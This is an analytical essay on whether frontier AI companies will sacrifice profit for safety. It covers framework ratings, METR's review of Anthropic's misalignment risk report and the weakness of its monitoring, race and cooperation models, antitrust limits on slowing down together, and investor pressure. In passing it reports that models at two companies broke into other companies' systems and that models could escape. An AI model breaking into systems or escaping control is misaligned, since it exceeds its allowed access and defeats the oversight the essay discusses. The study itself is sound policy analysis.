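### What safety frameworks commit companies to

A company could make its motives easier to judge by stating in advance what it would give up, and when. Safety frameworks are supposed to do this. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, rated the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers scored frameworks on each criterion from 0%, for not mentioning it, to 100%, for meeting the highest possible standard. They weighted the criteria and gave the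 four main areas equal importance.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
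| Best score on each criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere had the lowest score, 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise far more without devising new commitments.

The frameworks are especially vague about the decisions that would sacrifice the most revenue or time. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so they could decide against a pause without breaking their commitments. Most also left unclear who would make the final decision.

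Some of the low scores may reflect how new the field is, since nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their standards. The scores measure companies' written commitments, which can differ from what they do. For example, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. A company can also score well for setting a danger threshold that is far too high to be useful. Scoring took judgment, and SaferAI had helped G42, one of the 12 companies, write its framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, and in February 2026 the company weakened its commitment to pause.

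The fines for breaking a framework are also small. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. In May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Fortune, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. Companies have more reason to follow a framework if customers or employees punish them for breaking it, but that can happen only if the promises are clear enough for people to notice when one is broken.

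### Why Anthropic's risk was low

Sacrifices matter to the public only if they reduce the risk. Anthropic claimed in a report on its own risks that, as of July 2026, its models posed little danger of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

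In terms of the earlier model, METR's judgment suggests that Anthropic's risk was low mostly because p₀, the chance of a catastrophe without precautions, was still low. For example, if p₀ were 0.1% and Anthropic's precautions halved it, the risk would be 0.05%. If more capable models raised p₀ to 10% and the precautions still only halved it, the risk would be a hundred times higher, at 5%, even if Anthropic's budget and values stayed the same.

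Anthropic may still care about the result and be spending a great deal on safety methods that don't work well yet. METR's review covered the risk of models acting against people's wishes, not how well Anthropic prevents terrorists from misusing them. But Anthropic, whose framework was rated the best of the 12, still couldn't show convincingly that its precautions were what kept the public safe.

### What can be inferred about motive

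As in the earlier example of the doctor and the vaccine, each decision puts an upper or lower limit on a company's mission weight. Suppose a precaution costs a company N after subtracting all commercial benefits, and reduces other people's expected losses by B. If the company agrees with these estimates, its mission weight is at least N/B if it takes the precaution and below N/B if it declines.

For the OpenAI pauses and Moonshot's removal of data, N may well have been negative, because each company could have expected the trust it gained and the trouble it avoided to outweigh its losses. These decisions therefore don't rule out a mission weight of zero. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview doesn't rule it out either, because outsiders don't know how much Anthropic gave up in sales or how much the publicity was worth.

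Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best candidate for a real sacrifice, but it may have prevented very little harm. Hegseth had told the company that other suppliers would accept his terms. The Pentagon did later agree to a contract with OpenAI that allows AI to run autonomous attacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits on military use, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and would have had to trust the Pentagon. If the refusal cost Anthropic an expected $1 billion and spared other people an expected $1 billion, the formula would give the company a mission weight of 100%, which is implausibly high.

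Anthropic's leaders more likely refused because they thought taking part would be wrong, whoever else took part. Amodei defends building dangerous AI by arguing that others would build it anyway, yet he didn't apply that argument here. People with this motive may give up a lot of money to avoid an act they find wrong, but much less to reduce a risk they see as an ordinary part of their business. The refusal is therefore good evidence that profit isn't Anthropic's only aim, but weak evidence of how much it would spend to prevent a catastrophe.

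Companies also have a reason to publicize their sacrifices and keep quiet about the precautions they skip, so the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are. But some may have delayed a model without telling anyone. The record covers only a few companies and contains almost no evidence of what Google or Meta would give up.

The precautions that companies decline could be just as informative, as the warning from OpenAI's two employees shows. If better monitoring had delayed a release by a week, it would have cost OpenAI about $750 million, again assuming that sales double every year. If the executives believed the monitoring would spare outsiders an expected loss of $10 billion, declining it would imply a mission weight below 7.5%. But if they thought the warning was exaggerated and put that loss at only $100 million, they would have declined even while valuing strangers'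 losses as much as the company's own. An outsider who doesn't know what the executives believed at the time can't tell whether they gave little weight to strangers' losses or thought the danger was small.

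## What competition does to safety motives

The OpenAI executives who put the release schedule ahead of better monitoring were short of time largely because rivals were also about to release models. A company without rivals would lose little by running another test. Competition can therefore weaken every motive for caution, though it may also spread good precautions if companies copy one another.

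### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI turns out well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't matter, because only the first AI counts.

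A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI turns out well, 1 − e if another team's AI does, and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the team's enmity toward the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Consider two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's. If both choose the same s, each wins half the time. Now suppose that one of them lowers its safety by a small amount x. This has two effects:

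- Its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing, because the AI turns out well with probability s in either case and the team gets an extra e if the AI is its own. The expected gain is x·s·e/μ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster. The expected loss is x/2.

At s = μ/(2e), the gain equals the loss, so neither team wants to change its safety level. With n teams, each wins only 1/n of the time, so it has less to lose from its own carelessness, and the safety level drops to s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution.

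The result changes if the teams know everyone's capabilities. The strongest team then always wins, but it can't be so careful that the runner-up would gain by overtaking it. Let Δ be its lead in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff would be the same amount. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), which is at least as good as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The most safety a leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore proportional to its lead, and a leader with no lead takes no precautions.

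In a third version, each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams then take more risk than stronger ones. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), capped at 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1.5, which means the strongest possible team's advantage over the weakest is 1.5 times what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Enmity | Teams | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
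|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 0.09 | 2 | 0% | 18% | 6% |
| 0.09 | 5 | 0% | 10% | 14% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat a larger field. A newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarized in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), also supports having fewer companies, because splitting the same resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed.

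In the model, the risk is always lowest when the teams know nothing about any team's capabilities. This is an awkward result for people who want AI companies to be more open, but the model doesn't cover what happens when teams learn how careful the others are.

### Where a mission enters the race

A company's mission affects the race by lowering its enmity. In the earlier invented example, the company is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost everyone else $99 trillion. Suppose losing the race would also make the company worthless. If its leaders are selfish, they lose $1 trillion whether a rival succeeds or a disaster happens, so its enmity is 1. If they give the mission a weight of 1%, they count a disaster as a loss of about $2 trillion and a rival's success as a loss of $1 trillion, so enmity falls to about 0.5. With a weight of 10%, it falls to about 0.09. If five such companies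 know one another's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 75% when all are selfish, 54% when all have a weight of 1%, and 14% when all have a weight of 10%.

This assumes that the leaders think a rival's success would be good for the world. Suppose instead that the leaders of a company with a mission weight of 10% think a rival's AI would cost the world $50 trillion even if it worked, perhaps by keeping a dictator in power. They then count the rival's success as a loss of $6 trillion and a disaster as a loss of $10.9 trillion, so enmity rises to 0.55. A company that cares a lot about the world but distrusts its rivals may race about as hard as one that cares a tenth as much and trusts them.

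Caring also does less good when only one company does it. The model gives every team the same enmity, but its method can also be applied when one team always takes full precautions and the others are selfish. If there are two teams and neither knows anything about capabilities, the careful one reduces the chance of disaster from 25% to about 5%, because its rival can compete without skipping many precautions. With five teams, it reduces the chance only from 70% to 62%, because it wins about one race in a hundred and the other four keep racing one another. The chance would have been almost the same, 62.5%, if the careful team had stayed out of the race.

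In the two-team race, it would have been better still for one team to stay out. The other team would then have had no rival and, in this model, no reason to skip precautions, so the chance of disaster would have been zero. Real companies also skip precautions to save money, so the actual risk would be higher. Still, the model shows how a company can add to the danger without building an unsafe AI itself, by giving another company a rival.

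### When a rival's savings make caution expensive

Competition can also weaken a company's ethics when there is no race to be first. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumed that business owners value ethical conduct but spend less on it when they are poorer, as with most things they like. If a company saves money by acting unethically, it can lower its prices. Its competitors then earn less, and the owners who wanted to behave ethically are less willing to pay to do so.

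Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year and spends $5 billion of it on precautions that win no customers. A rival drops the same precautions and cuts its prices. Matching those prices reduces the careful company's earnings to $8 billion a year, so the precautions now take more than half of its earnings instead of a quarter. Its leaders may care about strangers as much as before and still decide that they can't afford the precautions.

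Shleifer's example of bribery shows which kinds of misconduct spread this way. A firm that bribes an official to reduce its taxes lowers its costs, so its competitors have to bribe too. But if an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm is entitled to, the bribe raises its costs, so the firm has a reason to complain to the police. Similarly, AI companies are likely to copy a rival that releases models faster by testing them less, but not one whose agents delete customers' files.

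Shleifer thought that moral pressure works best on companies with profits to spare. Protesters could influence Nike because it could charge extra for its brand, and rich universities could resist commercial temptations longer than poor ones. By this standard, Anthropic currently has enough money to act on moral concerns. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus and was generating cash. But it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only if its sales keep growing, so it has less freedom to give up revenue than its bank balance suggests.

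Shleifer doubted that markets would correct bad conduct by themselves. A factory that refuses to hire children may go bankrupt long before customers start to care about child labor. He still expected competition to improve ethics in the long run because it makes societies richer. Richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical behavior, both as consumers and through government enforcement, and their ideas of what is ethical tend to widen to include more people. Both changes took generations in the countries he had in mind, so they offer little protection from a danger that could arrive within a few years. However, a country that is already rich can afford to enforce safety rules now.

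Some theory also supports the opposite view. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) examined the excuse that "if I don't do it, someone else will" and found that intense competition need not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their acts by the consequences. But they also found that it may lower the standards of nonprofits and highly ethical suppliers, who might need protection from the market. If that is right, competition should worry the public most where an AI company's leaders were unusually scrupulous, because an ordinary profit-seeking company had fewer scruples to lose.

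### When rivals can cooperate

Competing AI companies don't always have to race. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make it easier for them to cooperate on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two developers each choose between safe and unsafe development, and the game's payoffs show how these conditions work.

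| Condition | Meaning | Payoff in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both do well if both are careful | 59 points each |
| Low exposure | A company loses little by being the only careful one | It gets 5.4 points, so exposure is high |
| Low advantage | A company gains little by being the only careless one | It gets 121.6 points if it avoids disaster, so the advantage is high |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if both are careless | 68 points each if they avoid disaster |
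| High trust | Each expects the other to be careful | Depends on the players |

The developers' choices depend on how likely carelessness is to end in disaster. Both will always be careless if the chance is below 51.5%, and both will be careful if it is above 92.1%. In between, each does best by copying what it expects the other to do. At a 70% chance of disaster, a developer should be careful if it sees at least a 40% chance that the other will be. At 55%, that threshold rises to about 85%. These thresholds come from invented payoffs, but they show that companies need more trust when the danger is smaller, since each then has more to gain by cheating.

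*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) found the same pattern in a model where two companies can change speed at any time. When the danger is low enough and the companies are impatient, they race forever. When the danger is intermediate, they may either race or slow down together. When it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either company. Slowing down together is easier if safety research advances quickly and the companies care more about the future. But even if safety research advances nearly as fast as AI, that alone can't rule out a race, since each company may race because it expects the other to.

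In models like this one, companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. The results differ because those teams choose only once. Companies that can watch each other over several years can respond if one of them speeds up, so each has more reason to keep its word.

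A disaster that kills everyone can deter companies less than one that ruins only the company at fault. In the game above, a careful developer keeps its 5.4 points even if its rival's recklessness ends badly. Suppose instead that one careless developer exposes both to the same chance of ruin, and that a second careless developer doesn't raise that chance. A developer whose rival is already careless then faces the same risk either way, and if it survives, it gets 68 points for being careless but only 5.4 for being careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the race to build human-level AI has this structure, and that the size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect any company's decision.

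If that were exactly true, even a mission weight of 100% would make no difference, since strangers' losses would cancel out along with the company's own. But the second company's carelessness almost certainly adds some risk, because its models can also escape or help a terrorist. If it adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, a company with a mission weight of 10% should count that as a loss of $109 billion.

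### What became of the promise to pause

AI companies have put some of this reasoning into their safety frameworks. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, September 2023) committed the company to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever its safety measures were inadequate for its models' abilities. A footnote said that other companies having dangerous models would not justify Anthropic having them too, because the company wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a separate statement from the same year, said the company was "unilaterally adopting" the policy.

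The next versions made more allowance for rivals.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever safety measures fall behind its models' abilities | Nothing |
| May 2025 | Until it has the required security | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| February 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures and it doesn't | It has no duty to delay unless it has a clear lead |
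| April 2026 | The same two cases, but it may also consider pausing in others | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised to pause training if necessary. But a new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding only a little to a danger that already existed. Anthropic promised to admit publicly that it had lowered them and to press the US government to act.

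Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped the company's promise to pause alone. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

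Anthropic still promises to delay in only two narrow cases. The first is when it has a clear lead, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similarly capable model. Even then, it promises to wait only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This is close to how the leader acts in the race model, where a company can be only as careful as its lead allows. The second case requires strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is under control. Neither case seems to have applied in 2026. OpenAI was too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

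In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it has not promised to. Neither statement restores the earlier promise, because a company is always free to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research center in Oxford, agreed that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause but pointed out that it had not lowered any of its existing protections. The dropped commitment would have constrained future models.

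One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. Critics answer that the company's promise not to let competitors rush it was meant for exactly that situation. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. He also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

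The timing supports the critics to some extent. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had passed a threshold for automating AI research. The policy was therefore closer to requiring burdensome measures than it had been in 2023. The better defense of Anthropic is that pausing alone might have done little good. In the race with five teams, a team that took full precautions barely changed the outcome. But that is also a reason to doubt the original promise, which may have led people to join, fund or trust the company.

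OpenAI made a similar allowance earlier. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with dangerous "High" capabilities until its safeguards have reduced the risk enough. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added that if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, check that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

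The last two conditions are weaker than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, each further company can plausibly claim to add little risk, even if five of them together add a lot. Keeping safeguards more protective than a careless rival's also isn't hard. If the rival's safeguards rate 20 out of 100, a company could cut its own from 80 to 21 and still meet that condition. The requirement to announce the change is probably the strongest of the four, because customers and employees could react to it.

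Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) went further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, where they argued that the framework as a whole does not ensure that OpenAI will take any particular precaution. Their claim is about what the text requires, and in practice OpenAI did pause training in 2026. But a company that can choose its precautions case by case can take fewer when a rival gets close.

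In its prospectus, Anthropic extended the same logic to slowing AI development in general. Mowshowitz read this to mean that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also thought Anthropic played down how much it was willing to give up for safety, as one would expect in a document meant to sell shares.

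### How far good practice spreads

Amodei's hope for a "race to the top" depends on rivals copying good practice. The best evidence that this happens is the spread of safety frameworks. No company had one until Anthropic published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI published its first on December 18, 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, and by December 2025 SaferAI could compare the frameworks of 12 companies.

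Anthropic deserves only part of the credit. It was the first company to adopt the idea, but METR had proposed it, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names METR's proposal as one of its influences. The British government was also promoting such policies in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024 many companies signed commitments to publish frameworks. California and the European Union have since required parts of them by law, and OpenAI (2026) presented its newer framework as an explanation of how it complies with those laws. Without Anthropic's example, governments might have been slower to believe that companies could write such policies, but they might have required them anyway.

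A company can also adopt a safety framework like its rivals' without being as cautious. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI rated let the company decide against a pause. Clauses that make allowances for careless rivals also seem to have spread. OpenAI and Anthropic both had one by May 2025, though neither necessarily copied the other. In the Future of Life Institute's grades, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so not every company is catching up with the best.

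Agreements with outside evaluators are a newer test of how competition affects safety motives. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have nearly the same access as its employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each will work inside the company on an agreed range of questions. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

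OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic. Altman had promised outsiders this kind of access in September, before Anthropic's announcement, and both companies had to reassure people after their models broke into other companies' systems. But once either company had agreed, the other would have found it awkward to refuse, which is the pressure a race to the top is supposed to create.

Evaluators could also make the companies trust each other more. METR now works inside both, so it could in principle tell each whether the other is keeping a promise, without revealing how either builds its models. Each would learn about the other's safety, which helps cooperation, but not about its capabilities. The agreements weren't designed for this, though, and both companies can redact some of what METR publishes.

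The two practices that have spread, publishing a framework and giving evaluators access, are a small burden compared with a delay. No company has yet shown that if it gives up months of progress, a rival will do the same. So far, the race to the top has worked where a company can match its rival's safety practices without falling behind.

### Why slowing down together may be illegal

If no company will slow down alone, they could all agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law may prohibit this. It forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A promise among the main sellers of AI to delay better models looks a lot like such an agreement, because buyers would pay for older models for longer and have fewer alternatives.

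On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on these grounds. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement. Companies may lawfully act alike if each decides for itself, even if it knows what the others are doing. But a chief executive who says his company will slow down if the others do comes close to offering them an agreement.

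Good intentions are a weak defense in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court called this argument an attack on competition itself. Courts judge an agreement mainly by its effects on competition and buyers. Most of the people a slowdown would protect are not buyers, so an antitrust court may give little weight to the harm they face, which AI companies also have too little reason to consider.

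Some kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Companies can generally share safety research or help write technical standards, as long as they don't use this work to fix prices or hold back products. They can also lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrict competition. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* therefore had a legal reason, as well as practical ones, to petition the US government instead of their employers.

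Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both can be right, because a company can use evaluators and improve its monitoring without a competitor's agreement, but a joint delay requires one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may do.

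An antitrust exemption would be risky because the companies deciding how fast AI should advance would also profit if smaller competitors had to wait, and executives could use safety meetings to discuss prices. A law that set the pace itself would avoid this problem, since officials would decide when companies had to wait. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can cite both antitrust law and its rivals as reasons for not slowing down, though antitrust law has never stopped a company from slowing down alone.

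## What investors and stock market listing do to safety motives

Frontier companies compete using money from investors, most of whom want a profit. An investor who buys at a high price gains only if the company keeps growing. A company that signs long contracts for data centers must pay for them whether or not its next model is ready. Once its shares trade on a stock exchange, anyone can see within minutes how investors react to a decision to wait.

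Investors can weaken a company's concern for strangers by replacing its leaders, which directly lowers the weight the company gives its mission. They can also keep the same leaders but give them more to lose by being cautious.

### How scrupulous owners can lose a scrupulous company

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that many shareholders would accept lower profits to avoid doing harm. A company can often avoid harm more cheaply than its owners could repair it with their dividends. For example, a retailer can stop selling high-capacity gun magazines, while its shareholders might spend far more on campaigns against gun violence and achieve less. Yet a listed company may end up pursuing only profit even if most of its owners would vote against that, a problem Hart and Zingales called amoral drift.

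Their main example is a takeover. In a version with invented numbers, an AI company is worth $1.5 trillion if it keeps a set of precautions and $1.6 trillion if it drops them. Most of its shareholders would vote to keep them. A bidder who doesn't care about the precautions offers $1.55 trillion. A shareholder with $100,000 of shares can make about $3,300 by selling, and she owns only one 15-millionth of the company, so her refusal would almost certainly not stop the takeover. She and all the other shareholders sell, and the bidder drops the precautions and gains $50 billion.

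The shareholders in this example have the same values as before, but they act differently because people feel less responsible for an outcome they can't affect. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to let shareholders vote on the policy, so that they decide together instead of selling individually.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, warned that the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic may not prevent a drift toward profit, because the people who supply a company's money and talent can push it in that direction even without a voting majority. OpenAI's investors and staff used similar influence in 2023, when they pressed successfully for Sam Altman's return as CEO.

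A hostile takeover of Anthropic is impossible for now, because the founders' special share carries more votes than all the others together. If Anthropic weakens its commitment to safety, the more likely cause is that the founders leave or need investors' money badly enough to change their plans.

### Whether shareholders would vote for caution

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales found that slightly altruistic shareholders choose what a benevolent planner would, assuming they can vote. A voter considers what would happen if her vote decided the matter. Suppose a precaution costs a $1.5 trillion company $10 billion and lowers the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. A shareholder with $100,000 of the company's stock would lose $667, and other people's expected losses would fall by about $99 billion. She should vote for the precaution even if she gives strangers' losses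 less than a millionth of 1% of the weight she gives her own. Someone who owned the whole company would pay the full $10 billion, so he would have to give strangers' losses roughly 10% of the weight he gives his own to favor the precaution.

If the catastrophe is human extinction, she doesn't need to care about strangers to favor the precaution. At the agencies' figure of $10 million per life, lowering her own chance of dying by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to her, fifteen times what she would lose on her shares. A selfish founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $133 million, and would favor the precaution only if he or she valued staying alive at $133 billion or more. Small shareholders therefore have stronger selfish reasons than founders to guard against extinction. They might still vote against the precaution if they thought a rival would run the same risk anyway, or if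 they were counting on AI to cure a disease they had.

Real shareholder votes differ from the ones in the model. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory, and many people own shares through funds whose managers vote for them. In February 2024, a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote. At Microsoft, a request for a report on AI-generated misinformation won about 21% in December 2023, and one for a report on the sources of its training data won about 36% a year later. These are respectable results for proposals that management opposed, but all three asked only for a report, and none would have made a company hold back an AI model. They are therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would vote if caution cost $10 billion.

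At several AI companies, outside shareholders couldn't win such a vote. Google's founders hold slightly more than half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has a majority at Meta. Anthropic has not been listed long enough to hold an annual meeting, but its founders' 50.1% would decide most questions there. It set aside up to 20% of its share sale for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), but that is only about 1% of the company. The founders' special share keeps out a ruthless bidder, but it also stops cautious shareholders from overruling the founders.

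### Investors who own the whole market

A large index fund owns a small part of nearly every listed company, so it loses money when one company harms the others. The law professor Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such funds have a financial reason to make oil companies cut emissions, because climate change would damage the rest of what they own. Jeffrey Gordon, in *Systematic Stewardship*, urged index funds to use their votes against risks that threaten the whole market, because owning many different shares doesn't protect against them.

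An AI catastrophe would be a risk of this kind. Suppose the world's listed companies are worth $100 trillion and a catastrophe would destroy half of that. The $10 billion precaution, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, saves the owners of the whole market an expected $50 billion. Someone who owned only the AI company would save an expected $1.5 billion, even if the catastrophe would wipe out the company's entire value. The index fund should therefore vote for the precaution and the other investor against it, even if both care only about money.

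Share prices reflect expected future profits, and a disaster can kill many people without reducing profits much. In early 2020 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost a third of its value in five weeks because of Covid. It had recovered by August, before most of the pandemic's deaths. If each life is valued at $10 million, the extinction of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. An investor who owned every share in the world and counted only money would stand to lose little more than 0.1% of that, which is still 67 times what Anthropic's owners had at stake at the listing price.

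Index funds also own the companies that profit most from fast AI development, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most institutional investors would in effect buy the whole group of large AI companies. A delay in AI development that protected the rest of the economy from some danger could greatly reduce the value of those holdings.

Investors who own shares in all the competing AI companies could still make the race less dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut corners because each wants to win. A fund that owns every team doesn't care which one wins, so its "enmity", the model's term for how much a team minds a rival winning, is close to zero. Funds can now buy shares in Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, and they have an indirect stake in OpenAI through Microsoft. But the chief executives of these companies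 own far more of their own company than of any other, and a fund that told them all to slow down might break antitrust law.

The best evidence that diversified owners will act to protect the rest of the market comes from ExxonMobil. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a tiny investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the oil company, won three seats on its board with votes from the three largest index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was unprepared for a world that used less oil. Two years later Exxon agreed to buy a large shale oil producer for about $60 billion, so the new directors did little to turn it away from oil. Engine No. 1 had also promised better returns, so it is hard to tell whether the funds voted to protect the rest of the market or just to improve Exxon.

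### What happened to other companies with social aims

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Few listed companies have faced that test. Laureate Education, a chain of private universities, became the first public benefit corporation to list its shares in 2017, and gave up the status in 2021 after selling much of its business. Veeva, a software company that listed in 2013, adopted the status in 2021. Its shareholders approved the change almost unanimously, but a company that sells software to drugmakers rarely has to choose between profit and other people's safety.

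Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, shows what impatient investors can do to a company that is not a public benefit corporation. When it listed in 2015, it held a certificate from a nonprofit for its treatment of workers and the environment. In 2017, with its shares well below their early price, an investment firm demanded lower costs and a possible sale. Etsy replaced its chief executive and laid off more than a fifth of its staff. Keeping the certificate would have required becoming a public benefit corporation, and Etsy let it lapse instead. Its share price rose many times over in the next four years.

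The French food company Danone wrote social and environmental goals into its legal purpose in June 2020, with 99% of the shareholder vote in favor. Danone kept that legal purpose, but nine months later its board removed Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive who had championed the change, after two investment firms complained that Danone's shares had done worse than its competitors'.

In both cases the investors complained about weak performance, and Etsy was losing money, so the social aims may have had little to do with the outcome. But investors could remove the person who cared most about those aims without opposing the aims themselves. Danone's shareholders supported the mission when it cost them nothing, and many lost patience when returns fell behind. The special share protects Anthropic's founders from being removed by investors as Faber was.

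### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and used the first page to remind investors of its legal duty to balance their interests with its mission. Shareholders have therefore been warned that it may give up profit for safety. But they will find it easier to judge its profit than its public benefit, because it has to publish its earnings every quarter, while its reports on its public benefit have described effort instead of results, as Chakravorti noted.

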